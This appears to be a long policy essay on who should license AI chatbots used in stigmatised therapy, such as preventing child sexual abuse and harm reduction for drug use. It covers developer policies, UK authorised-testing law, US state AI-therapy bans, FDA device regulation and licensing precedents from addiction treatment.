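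Suppose the man who fears acting on his attraction writes to an anonymous chat service because his sister has asked him to babysit and he does not trust himself. The model drafts a reply suggesting how he could say no and whom he could call. This is personal advice about managing his condition, so a counsellor would probably have to approve it before he sees it. If, to use invented figures, each check takes a minute and the conversation runs to 25 replies, the counsellor spends 25 minutes on it, which may be little better than writing the replies herself. If she only glances at the drafts to save time, the review is no longer meaningful.

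A small service could manage this. The chat line that Gregg and colleagues described averaged little more than one user a day. But such a service could not give personal advice at midnight unless a counsellor was awake, and round-the-clock availability is one of the main reasons to use a model.

If the man is anonymous, the reviewer can still correct bad advice, but she is no better than the model at spotting a false purpose. The service may also not know which state or country he is in, and so whether the law there requires the reviewer to hold a licence.

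Anthropic exempts several kinds of work from review, including general information, explanations of advice a qualified person has already given, and the mechanical application of fixed rules. Where the law allows, it also exempts some decisions that are wholly in the patient's favour. The policy does not discuss the cases below, so the middle column is an interpretation of how the rule might apply to these services.

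| What the model does | Review first? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what pedophilic disorder is or how naloxone works | No | General information |
| Asks a fixed list of questions and passes the answers to a counsellor | Probably not | The model makes no judgement about the person |
| Reminds a patient of a plan his therapist wrote | No, if it adds nothing new | Explains existing advice |
| Suggests a new plan for a situation he describes | Yes | Personal treatment advice |
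| Tells him that his answers point to a disorder | Yes | Diagnosis |
| Grants him a place in a treatment programme | No | Wholly favourable decision |
| Ends his place in the programme | Yes | Decision about access to care |

The most useful exemption covers advice a professional has already given. A therapist could agree a plan with a patient in person, and the model could then help the patient remember and follow it between sessions, at any hour. An anonymous service cannot do this for a new user, because no professional has yet advised him. It could explain things in general terms, ask set questions and bring in a counsellor for the rest. That covers level 1 and perhaps a cautious form of level 2, but level 3 would require a person on duty.

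Advice for the woman who injects heroin is harder to classify. A recommendation about her buprenorphine dose is plainly medical, but advice on using heroin more safely is not obviously "treatment", though it could matter just as much to her survival. Wang and colleagues found that models often get doses and timings wrong, so a careful service would review both kinds of advice.

Switching to OpenAI might not solve the problem, because ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* reports that its October 2025 terms forbid customers from automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review.

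The drawback of the review rule is that it removes the cheapest and most available form of the service. It still seems right as a starting condition for level 3, where nobody has yet shown that unreviewed advice is safe. If supervised services found that counsellors almost never needed to correct the drafts, they would have good grounds for asking Anthropic to relax the rule.

### What no customer can unlock

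Both developers have a fixed ban on sexual content involving minors. This is the only content in OpenAI's category of things a model must never produce. The ban covers both real and fictional children, and the model must not elaborate on such content, justify it or suggest other ways to find it. If a user asks for a story about a sexual relationship between a pupil and a teacher, the model should refuse, but it can offer a version that deals with the consequences and leaves out sexual detail.

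Anthropic forbids anyone to use its models to sexualise minors, including in fiction and roleplay, or to promote sexual relationships between adults and children. It also bans help with grooming, abuse or concealing abuse. It treats everyone under 18 as a minor, regardless of local law.

A prevention service can work within these limits. The therapist needs to know that a patient has offended, what led up to it and when he is most at risk of reoffending. Neither she nor a model helping him plan an excuse not to babysit needs a sexual description of a child. If the patient volunteers details that the model should not repeat, the model can still acknowledge what he has said and ask what happened beforehand.

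OpenAI's rule may permit this, since it allows factual, non-graphic discussion in educational contexts and in accounts of personal harm. A man describing harm he has done to someone else does not quite fit either category, so a clinic should ask OpenAI to confirm that the exception covers him.

The ban affects some clinical tasks. OpenAI lets its models summarise or translate many kinds of restricted material that a user supplies, but not sexual content involving minors, so a therapist who wanted help with her notes would have to ask for a non-graphic summary. Anthropic's grooming rule covers content designed to impersonate a minor. That would probably rule out an empathy exercise where the model speaks as a child victim, though therapists can teach empathy in other ways.

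Enforcement could be a bigger problem for a prevention service than the ban itself. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that when somebody tries to create or upload abuse material through a deployer's app, OpenAI notifies the deployer and gives it a chance to ban the user, in addition to making any report to the authorities. If the deployer fails to deal with a persistent pattern, OpenAI bans the deployer.

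This is sensible for a homework app. But many of the Berlin patients had used abuse images before therapy, so a prevention service should expect some attempts. If it bans the patient, he loses help just as he relapses, but if it keeps him, everyone else may lose the service. An access agreement could instead require the clinic to remove him from the AI tool at once and pass him to a human clinician. An anonymous service would struggle to do that, because he could close the window before the handover.

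### Artificial images as a substitute

One proposal would require an exception to the prohibition. Its proponents argue that artificial sexual material depicting children could serve as a therapeutic substitute for people who might otherwise view recordings of real abuse. They compare this to the use of buprenorphine in place of heroin as a form of harm reduction, claiming that an image made without a child does less damage than a recording of an assault and that a man who has the substitute may stop looking for recordings.

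The comparison holds only if the substitute reduces the harmful behaviour, as buprenorphine does. No study seems to have tested whether artificial abuse images reduce offending, and they might instead strengthen sexual interest in children or be used alongside real images.

British law makes this hard to test. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, creating, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images is already a crime, even if AI made them. The Act adds an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator adapted to produce them, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force when the Act became law. A supporter of the proposal might try to extend its defence for acts done to prevent crime to cover treatment, but the defence applies to the generator, and a patient's possession of the images is a separate offence.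 OpenAI says that creating or possessing child sexual abuse material, including simulated material, is also illegal in the United States.

The British government's main objection is that artificial images often involve real children. Offenders train image generators on abuse recordings or on photographs of a child they know. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images and works to remove them, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Offenders also use artificial images to groom and blackmail children, and the growing volume could make it harder to identify real victims. The foundation found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, judging by the percentage increase in the factsheet.

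A clinic that used wholly invented images from a model with no abuse material in its training data would avoid some of these harms, but not all. If an image left the clinic, police would take it for a picture of a real child they needed to identify. The government also argues that artificial images normalise abuse. The factsheet cites no study for this, but the burden of proof falls on those who want to supply the material. They have no evidence that it helps, and existing therapy does not use it, so a licensing scheme should keep the prohibition.

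### Testing a ban without breaking the law

A developer that relaxes a model for frank conversation should check that the fixed prohibition still holds. The obvious way is *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But testers who produce abuse images this way may have committed a crime. OpenAI says that US law prevents it from red teaming its models with such material, even if simulated, and that this makes its safeguards harder to test thoroughly. It wants governments to legally protect responsible work of this kind.

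In November 2025 the British government announced a scheme that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). A group of experts would help design safeguards to keep illegal material from leaking and to look after the researchers who have to see it.

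The 2026 Act gives the Secretary of State power to create the scheme by regulation. Authorised testers would have a defence when they investigate whether somebody has built a system to produce prohibited material, or test whether a system can produce it. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and set penalties for breaches and fees to recover costs. This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers must make the regulations and authorise testers before any tester is protected. Presenting the plan to the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said that testing would be subject to strict conditions and oversight (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

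Hanson (2025), in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the Lords, explained that the defence would cover text, such as advice on grooming, as well as images. This matters for therapy because a chat service is most likely to fail in the text it writes. The Act's list of relevant offences includes possession of written guidance on abusing children, so without the defence, a tester who got a chatbot to produce such guidance could be at legal risk.

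Authorisation is voluntary. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but said testing should be mandatory. For a clinic's adjusted model, whoever grants the licence could make testing mandatory by withholding the licence until an authorised tester has examined the model.

Clinics would have their own reasons to want the test. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, the Act also makes it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces certain proscribed content. The Act also makes organisations criminally liable for a wider range of offences by their senior managers.

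The testing scheme does not permit anyone to treat patients with AI, but it is the closest example here of a public licence for handling AI around this subject. A therapy licence could copy its named holders, conditions and provisions for suspension. The developers' programmes already have versions of these, but in those programmes the company that sells the model also decides who gets it.

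## What the law requires of AI used in therapy

Even with a developer's permission to use its AI, a clinic in the United States must follow its state's rules on who may practise therapy and, depending on what it says the AI is for, federal law on medical devices. In *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide from the app maker Veisund, Moen (2026) counted eighteen chatbot laws, all less than two years old, in sixteen states by late October 2026.

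### How many states ban AI therapy?

The usual count of states that ban AI therapy chatbots is seven. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont in November. Moen found only six laws aimed specifically at AI therapy or mental-health chatbots. He included Utah, which allows such chatbots under conditions, and left out Colorado and Maine. Neither list includes Idaho or Nebraska, but MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes an Idaho law much like Tennessee's, and Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes a similar law in Nebraska.

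The counts differ because the laws forbid different things. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) covers the newer laws, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) summarises the 2025 laws in Illinois and Nevada.

| State | What companies may not do | How therapists may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | For administration, notes and tracking progress, with review |
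| Maine | The same, except in approved research or with certain federally authorised tools | To draft plans for approval, but not to hold therapeutic conversations |
| Rhode Island | The same as Illinois | Not for independent decisions or treatment plans |
| Vermont | The same, except in approved research | With any tool that meets federal privacy law, if the therapist reviews and approves the service |
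| Nevada | Program an AI to do a therapist's work, or say that it can | For administration only, with accuracy checks |
| Colorado | Say that an AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed professional | To draft plans for approval, and to talk with clients while the therapist takes part live |
| Tennessee | Present an AI as a qualified mental health professional | The law is about claims, not therapists' own use |

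Colorado's place among the seven is doubtful. *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) restricts therapists closely but limits only what companies may claim. Others describe the law more broadly. Becker's Behavioral Health lists it as a ban on therapy chatbots, and the law's sponsor, Gretchen Rydin, told Digital Health Insights that a licensed human must administer all psychotherapy. Under the text, a start-up with no therapists can apparently run a chatbot that discusses people's troubles, as long as it does not call this psychotherapy or promise a therapist's confidentiality. Colorado's older rules on unlicensed practice might still apply. If they don't, the start-up faces looser limits than a clinic with trained staff.

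The ban in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) may also have a gap. It covers services delivered through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and defines a therapeutic decision as a final choice about diagnosis or treatment. A company whose chatbot only talks could argue that it makes no such decisions. A court might reject this argument, because the bill's supporters described their main aim as prohibiting independent AI therapy bots, according to VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care* (2026).

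Sources disagree on when Rhode Island's therapy law takes effect. Becker's Behavioral Health gives 1 January 2027, but Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) gives 22 June 2026. The January date belongs to a separate Rhode Island law on companion chatbots, so Becker's may have confused the two.

States enforce these laws partly through professional boards, which can discipline therapists, and partly through consumer-protection law, which applies to companies. Colorado, Maine and Vermont use both. Vermont and Tennessee let private individuals sue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026). In Illinois, a state department can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law firm Orrick lists no specified penalty for Rhode Island's therapy act.

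### When kindness counts as therapy

The difficult term in these laws is "therapeutic communication". In Colorado it includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to a distressed client in a professional setting. That definition affects even permission level 2, where the model only listens and asks questions. If the man who fears acting on his attraction to children writes to a clinic at midnight, a calm and sympathetic reply would probably count as therapeutic communication. The clinic's model could then send it only while a therapist took part in real time.

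Colorado law explicitly states that reading a conversation afterwards does not count as taking part in real time. A counsellor who approves each reply before the client sees it, as Anthropic's policy appears to require for personal advice, probably does meet the requirement. The clinic would have fewer legal problems if the model only collected facts, because Colorado treats intake questionnaires and mood ratings as support tasks that need no live therapist. The law therefore makes it easier to use AI as a questionnaire than as a sympathetic listener, which may be the wrong choice for someone who has never told anyone about their problem.

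Colorado exempts tools for therapeutic homework, coaching and safety planning, provided they do not diagnose or treat a disorder and carry a clear statement that they are no substitute for clinical care. A model that reminded the man, at any hour, of a plan he had made with his therapist might qualify. But helping a patient follow a treatment plan is close to treating him, so a cautious clinic would ask its professional board first.

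Illinois law raises similar problems. In *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025) consider a program that texts patients to ask if they have done their therapy homework. Earlier research found that such messages helped only when patients who had done the work received praise, but the praise might count as therapeutic communication under the act. They also ask whether software that alerts a therapist to signs of suicide risk would break the act's ban on AI detecting emotions or mental states. A secure hospital would face the same question about a tool that warned staff of a patient's growing anger. The act's prohibitions apply even if the patient consents.

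Vermont gives therapists more freedom, and its definition of a mental health professional includes drug counsellors and peer support providers. A syringe service there could probably use AI in its conversations about drug use without hiring new staff, if its existing staff reviewed and approved the AI's output. This may change soon, because the state's AI advisory council must recommend further legislation on professionals' use of AI by 15 January 2027.

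### Research as a way in

Illinois has no procedure for showing that a therapy chatbot is safe and then getting permission to use it. Szoke and colleagues think it should have one, so that consenting patients can use tools with strong evidence behind them. They also worry that the act may obstruct the research needed to produce such evidence, because it does not explicitly exempt studies.

Other states make exceptions for research. In Vermont, a company may offer AI mental health services as part of a study approved by an *institutional review board*, a committee that examines the ethics of research on people. Colorado lets therapists help test AI under such a board's oversight, but nobody may offer the system to consumers or use it for psychotherapy outside the research. Orrick describes a similar exception in Maine.

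In these three states, a research ethics committee is therefore the nearest thing to a licensing authority for a frank therapy chatbot. The committee reviews the whole plan before any patient takes part, and it can demand changes or refuse permission. But its permission covers only the study, so patients could lose the chatbot when the research ends. Many committees also belong to the university or hospital that wants to do the research. Vermont's exception is more complicated because the federal rule it cites covers using patients' records in research, not testing treatments on patients.

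Vermont also has an exception that lets therapists prescribe or recommend software authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Colorado's exception is nearly useless for treatment, because it covers FDA-authorised behavioural health products only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, which are the usual reasons for seeking authorisation.

### When software becomes a medical device

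In American law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA judges intent largely by what the maker claims. If a company advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression, it will generally need the FDA's authorization before selling it. If it offers the same chatbot for everyday stress, it may escape review as a wellness product. The FDA can look past a disclaimer when a company's other conduct contradicts it, but a company still has good reason to understate what its product does.

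The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate generative AI, which writes its own replies. Its digital health advisers discussed it in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when they focused on mental-health products. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, which Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) analyses.

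The paper rates risk on two scales. One measures how much the software controls what happens, from giving information to acting on its own. The other measures how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong answer. Software used to explain what naloxone does is low on the first scale, and software that changes a patient's buprenorphine dose is high on both. Software used to advise the man who fears he will offend might only make suggestions, but a bad suggestion could lead to a child being harmed, so it would be high on at least the second scale.

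The FDA would judge the finished product rather than the model inside it. A developer could voluntarily give the agency a file about its model for device makers to cite, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this would not authorise the model for any medical use. A prevention service built on Claude or ChatGPT would still have to prove that its own version was safe and effective. It would also need a way to detect when the developer updated the model, since an update could invalidate the test results.

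The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not say which chatbots count as devices, which is the most important question for a small service. Nor does it say how much testing each level of risk would require. The agency's web page for the paper stresses that it is not guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal powers it would need. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. Until then, companies will have to learn from individual decisions, of which there are few. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most contain no generative AI. There may be no precedent for mental-health conditions.

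More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That is fair for a fault in the model, but a developer cannot tell whether a clinic gave the chatbot to unsuitable patients or ignored its warnings.

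The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, liked the two scales but opposed FDA regulation of software outside the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber is right that the FDA cannot review everything that gives health information. But the FDA would not examine a service offering stigmatised treatment just outside the definition, even though it may hold much the same conversations as one just inside it.

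In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch if the maker monitored the product closely afterwards. This could help small services. A prevention programme with a few hundred patients a year would benefit more than most, because it may never be able to run the large trial that the maker of a depression app can.

Britain and the European Union also start from the maker's intended purpose. The British regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under EU rules that have applied since May 2021, independent certification bodies check most medical software before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in such products. These were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

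### An anonymous chat under four sets of rules

Suppose a charity wants to run an anonymous AI chat for adults who are worried about their sexual thoughts. The chat is open all night, responds to what people tell it and helps them plan how to avoid risky situations. No human reads the replies before they go out.

In **Illinois** the charity would almost certainly have to stop. Making a plan with a distressed man about his behaviour is therapeutic communication, and no licensed professional is providing it. Good trial results would not help, because the act has no process for approving effective tools. The charity could offer general information and refer people to a counsellor, though Szoke and colleagues say it is unclear whether the act allows even automated intake.

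The charity also cannot easily keep Illinois residents out. It could block internet addresses that appear to be in the state, but these do not reliably show where someone is, and asking a frightened man where he lives may make him leave. He can still ask the same questions of an ordinary chatbot whose developer does not claim to offer therapy, so the ban restricts the service designed for him more than the general one.

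Utah would probably allow a chatbot that delivers a stigmatised intervention. MultiState contrasts Utah with the states that ban AI from providing direct therapeutic services, because it allows mental-health chatbots that make proper disclosures. Disclosure is useful because it tells users that they are confiding in a machine, but they still cannot tell whether the advice is any good.

Whether the FDA must review the chat depends largely on how the charity's website describes it. A chat offered as treatment for pedophilic disorder looks like a medical device and needs review, but one offered as a place to talk and find help may not be a device. The charity could also truthfully say that it exists to prevent crime. Many of its users will have no diagnosis, because attraction to children is not enough for one, and the main beneficiaries are children who will never use the service. A law about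 treating disease may not fit such a service.

The same ambiguity arises in the **United Kingdom**, where the MHRA would regulate the chat only if it had a medical purpose. Britain has no equivalent of the Illinois ban. British law reserves some titles, such as clinical psychologist, for registered professionals, but anyone may call themselves a counsellor or psychotherapist. The charity could probably launch the chat without approval from a health regulator. It would still have to obey the criminal law, including the new chatbot offence in the Crime and Policing Act.

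Other American states could add smaller obligations. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes laws on chatbots that hold continuing conversations. Most of these laws cover only bots with human-like traits. Common requirements include telling users that they are talking to AI, having a procedure for crises and not misrepresenting the bot as a licensed professional, all of which a sensible charity would do anyway. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and nine more take effect in 2027.

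So the same chat is illegal in one place and largely unsupervised in others. The charity and its users need somebody to examine the service, allow it on conditions and close it if it does harm, but none of the four places provides this.

### Who should give permission?

Developers can act fastest, and they know more about their models' weaknesses than any outsider. But patients cannot vote them out, and a clinic they turn down may have nobody to appeal to. Developers also have a financial interest in how strict the rules are. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. A developer that fears bad publicity might also refuse every prevention programme, however good, because the income would never be worth the scandal.

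Professional boards understand therapy and can revoke a therapist's licence. They are less prepared to regulate software, as California found in 2026 when its legislators considered a bill similar to the Illinois law. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted AI to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy, according to Ibarra (2026), in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*. The bill made the "appropriate licensing board" responsible for enforcement. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the idea but pointed out that if a chatbot did not claim to be a particular kind of therapist, it would be unclear whether the appropriate board was the medical, nursing or psychology board, or the Board of Behavioral Sciences itself.

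The board expected about 150 more complaints a year about its licensees and asked for only one half-time analyst, though it could not estimate the cost of pursuing companies. The complaints it had already received were about therapists, including one who had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool. A half-time analyst can investigate a complaint like that, but testing whether a model gives safe answers to thousands of different disclosures takes other skills.

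Device regulators have more of those skills, but their authority is mostly over the product. RAPS reports that at an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI, some panel members questioned whether the agency should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. One speaker, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, thought local governance probably mattered more than national rules because values are often local. But local values can be the problem for these patients, because a hospital board in a hostile town may not want to be known for treating men who are attracted to children.

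The best licensing body is probably a public health authority that already inspects clinics, with a legal duty to consult people who can test software. It could visit the service, read its records, and suspend it without waiting for a patient to sue. If a product is marketed as a treatment for a disorder, the authority could rely on the device regulator's findings instead of repeating the tests. In practice, the developer could still refuse access to a model it hosts, but it should have to give reasons when it refuses a clinic that the authority has approved.

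A serious objection is that the authority might receive applications for years and never approve one. Ministers and governors control health authorities, and few politicians would enjoy defending a licence for an AI that talks to potential child abusers. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would make it harder for the authority to refuse applications by delaying them, but would not protect the scheme from a legislature that wanted to abolish it. Until such an authority exists, approved research is the most realistic place to start in the states that allow it.

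### Models that anyone can download

Anybody can download a capable model and remove many of its restrictions, and developers' access programmes cannot control those who do. If licensing depended on developers, careful clinics would have to wait for approval, while the people most likely to ignore the rules could avoid them entirely.

This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to developers, but a weaker one against licensing by a public authority. The Illinois and Vermont bans apply to whoever offers the service, regardless of who made the underlying model. The FDA would also judge the finished device. A clinic that treated patients with an adjusted copy of Llama would need the same permission as one that used Claude.

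A downloaded model has an advantage for testing because it stays the same until the clinic replaces it, whereas a hosted model may change after the tests are over. Szoke and colleagues point out that moving from one version of Llama to the next may mean a tool has to be tested again. A clinic with its own copy can decide when to make that move. But it also takes on work that a developer would otherwise do, such as looking for misuse and repairing newly discovered faults, and an authority should ask who will do it.

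Licensing and therapy laws do not cover a man who runs an unrestricted model at home and asks it for advice, because he is not offering a service to anyone. The criminal law on abuse material still applies to him. Banning licensed services would not stop him from using the private model. He is more likely to give it up if there is a service he can trust, and a licence could give him some reason to trust that service.

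## Who should hold the licence

A licence could name a clinician, an institution or a product, and some doctors have proposed licensing the AI itself. The choice determines whom inspectors visit, who loses permission after a serious mistake, and where patients can turn if the service closes. Addiction treatment is useful for comparing these options because the United States has licensed clinicians, clinics and software for the same group of patients.

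### The clinician

Until 2000, Americans who wanted an opioid medicine for their addiction had to get it from a federally approved methadone clinic. *At a Crossroads* (Dhillon, Feulner and colleagues, 2024) traces the changes since then. A law passed in 2000 let doctors apply for a waiver to prescribe certain less tightly controlled opioids in an ordinary office. In practice this meant buprenorphine, which the FDA approved in 2002. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices controlled drugs, gave each waiver holder a second registration number beginning with X, so people called the permission the X-waiver.

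| Year | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Doctors must take 8 hours of training and may treat 30 patients at a time |
| 2006 | The limit rises to 100 patients after the first year |
| 2016 | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can apply after 24 hours of training; the highest limit rises to 275 |
| 2021 | Clinicians with 30 patients or fewer can skip the training |
| 2023 | The waiver ends, and any clinician with an ordinary DEA registration can prescribe buprenorphine |

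Uptake was slow. In 2012 only 16% of psychiatrists had a waiver, and nearly 30 million people lived in counties without buprenorphine treatment. *Impact of the Communities That HEAL Intervention on Buprenorphine-Waivered Practitioners*, a report from a trial of local overdose prevention, found that only about half of waiver holders were prescribing when the trial began. The patient cap rarely limited them. In a 2018 survey of 4,225 clinicians, 13.1% of waiver holders had treated close to their maximum number in the previous month. Clinicians more often cited the complicated application, the lack of mentors and a referral network, and fear of a DEA audit.

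The end of the waiver therefore tested whether the licence itself had been the obstacle. In the first year, the number of prescribers grew much faster than the number of patients. The University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* reports that Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues counted 53,600 prescribers in December 2023, 11,500 more than a year earlier. The Dayton Daily News put that rise at 27% and reported that the number of patients rose about 2%, to around 845,000. On those figures, the average number of patients per prescriber fell from about 20 to about 16.

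State studies mostly agree. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* (Hayes, Cash and colleagues, 2025) compared the year before the waiver ended with the year after and found no change in the trend of monthly prescriptions. It also found no change in the trend after the training rule changed in 2021. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* examined the 2021 change in 33 communities in four states. A year later, the number of waiver holders who prescribed was 3.2% higher than expected from the earlier trend in Kentucky, 6.9% lower in Ohio and no different in Massachusetts and New York.

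One study, *Assessing the Initial Impact of X-Waiver Elimination on Buprenorphine Prescribing*, did find an increase. In the electronic records of about a million adults with opioid addiction, new buprenorphine treatment rose by 14% after the waiver ended. The total could still have stayed flat if more people also dropped out. National pharmacy data only partly support that explanation. *Buprenorphine Dispensed by Pharmacies and Administered in Emergency Departments* (Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found that retention fell between 2019 and 2025, but the rate of new treatment in urban counties also fell.

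The waiver may still have done harm despite these results. After twenty years of needing special permission to prescribe buprenorphine, doctors may have come to see it as somebody else's job, and a repeal would not change that in a year. Hayes and colleagues note that after France deregulated the drug, treatment rose by more than 95% between 1995 and 1999 and overdose deaths fell by 79%, although a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of this came from deregulation.

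Practical help may matter more than permission. The Michigan Opioid Collaborative has offered clinicians free consultations and training since 2017, starting in some counties before others. The numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply soon after it reached a county, but did not rise in counties still waiting. Comparing counties in this way gives better evidence than comparing one year with the next, although some of the researchers had worked on the programme and the early counties may have differed from the later ones.

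There is also little sign that strict rules on prescribing buprenorphine were preventing deaths. *Trends and Characteristics of Buprenorphine-Involved Overdose Deaths* (Tanz, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined 74,474 opioid overdose deaths between July 2019 and June 2021. Officials relaxed the rules during this period because of the pandemic. Buprenorphine was involved in 2.6% of the deaths, and its share did not grow. However, frank therapy chatbots are much less well studied than buprenorphine was by then.

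An authority that licensed individual therapists to use AI could easily end up with a long register and few working services. It would also hold therapists responsible for some failures they cannot prevent. A therapist can judge whether a reply suits her patient, but she cannot repair a faulty filter or stop her employer from switching to a cheaper model.

The DEA made a similar choice in telemedicine. In December 2026, it published the rules for a new licence for clinicians who prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never examined in person. According to Kuntz's *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (2026), the basic registration covers buprenorphine, while an advanced one adds stimulants and other tightly controlled drugs and is open to only seven specialties, including psychiatry. The DEA had also proposed registering the online platforms through which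 clinicians see these patients, but its *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) says it is "no longer pursuing" that idea for now.

Dropping platforms from the licensing rules may be tolerable when a human writes every prescription, but with a chatbot, the platform writes the replies. The DEA's timetable would not suit AI either, because the new licence takes effect in January 2027 but clinicians do not have to report data on these prescriptions until 2032. An AI service could hold millions of conversations in five years, so it should report from its first day.

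### The institution

For methadone, the licence belongs to the clinic, which American regulators call an opioid treatment programme. Patients can rarely get methadone for addiction anywhere else. Federal rules require each clinic to pass an accreditation body's inspection of its care, get certified by the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), and register with the DEA to handle the drug. The clinic must also name a sponsor, who answers for the whole programme, and a medical director. SAMHSA's *Medications for the Treatment of Opioid Use Disorder* (2024) sets out the standards for accreditation, certification and treatment.

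Methadone clinics spread quickly in the early 1970s with White House support, but without the wider rehabilitation services that patients needed. According to Dhillon and colleagues, regulators reacted by restricting who could enter treatment, what dose patients could have and how much they could take home. A 1974 law then made clinics register every year, and clinics became scarce. By a 2022 estimate, 18.2% of Americans have no methadone clinic within reach, and about 78,000 of them would probably attend one if they could.

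Methadone works well. In a review of 31 trials, it kept more patients in treatment than buprenorphine did when doses were low or flexible. The trials tested the drug, so they offer little evidence of what certification adds. Uncertified methadone clinics are illegal, so researchers have no ordinary comparison group for measuring that effect.

Institutions can also be more cautious than their licences require. The public health organisation Vital Strategies notes that methadone programmes often set stricter rules than state and federal law, which can stop patients from taking home as much medicine as the law allows. A hospital with an AI licence might similarly block the frank answers it applied for the licence to provide.

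Rules for AI would need revising far more often than the rules for methadone treatment have been. The 2024 revision of the methadone rules was the first substantial one in more than 20 years, according to SAMHSA's *42 CFR Part 8 Final Rule*. Some states have since made methadone easier to get, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Are Increasing Access to Methadone Clinics* (2026), but an opinion article in Reason, *This Congress has one last chance to unlock methadone treatment*, was still urging Congress to act in November 2026.

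Despite this record, an institution is a better licence holder than a clinician. It signs the contract with the developer, keeps the records and can pay compensation. If the responsible therapist resigns, it can appoint another without closing the service. Distance is also less of a problem for a chat service than for a clinic that patients may have to visit every day, although patients still need to be able to reach a human clinician.

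### One service at a time

A good hospital can still run a bad project. Canada deals with this by examining each supervised consumption site separately. At these sites, people take illegally bought drugs while staff watch for overdoses. Possessing the drugs is a crime, so each site needs an exemption from the Government of Canada's *Controlled Drugs and Substances Act* (1996).

The applicant must explain how the site is meant to benefit public health. It must also supply any information it has on the likely effect on crime, the local need, the site's management, its resources, and support or opposition in the community. The minister can invite public comments for 45 to 90 days and must publish the decision, with reasons for any refusal. Health Canada's *Apply to run a supervised consumption site* says that exemptions generally last a year. Anyone who wants to continue must send updated information,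 including any on the site's effects on public health.

These rules once included 26 application criteria, according to 2016 testimony on openparliament.ca, a record of Canadian parliamentary debates. Parliament shortened the list in 2017. A long list gives a hostile minister more grounds for finding an application incomplete. But the witness said that most of the 26 criteria resembled guidance from British Columbia and Quebec, so many of them were probably reasonable.

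Permission to operate a service does not guarantee money for staff. Health Canada approved a site in Peterborough, Ontario, on the condition that it find operating funds. Peterborough Currents' *Health Canada grants conditional approval of consumption and treatment services site* reported that only 16 of the province's 19 exempted sites had provincial funding.

An AI licence should cover one specific service, defined by its patients, staff, model and permission level. A university hospital licensed to use a model to advise people who inject drugs should have to apply again before using it with men on a secure ward.

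### The product

Pear Therapeutics, an American company, obtained FDA authorisation for the treatment programs themselves, reSET for drug addiction and reSET-O for opioid addiction. Both delivered cognitive behavioural therapy through an app, and a clinician had to prescribe them. Pear brought the first program of this kind to market in 2017.

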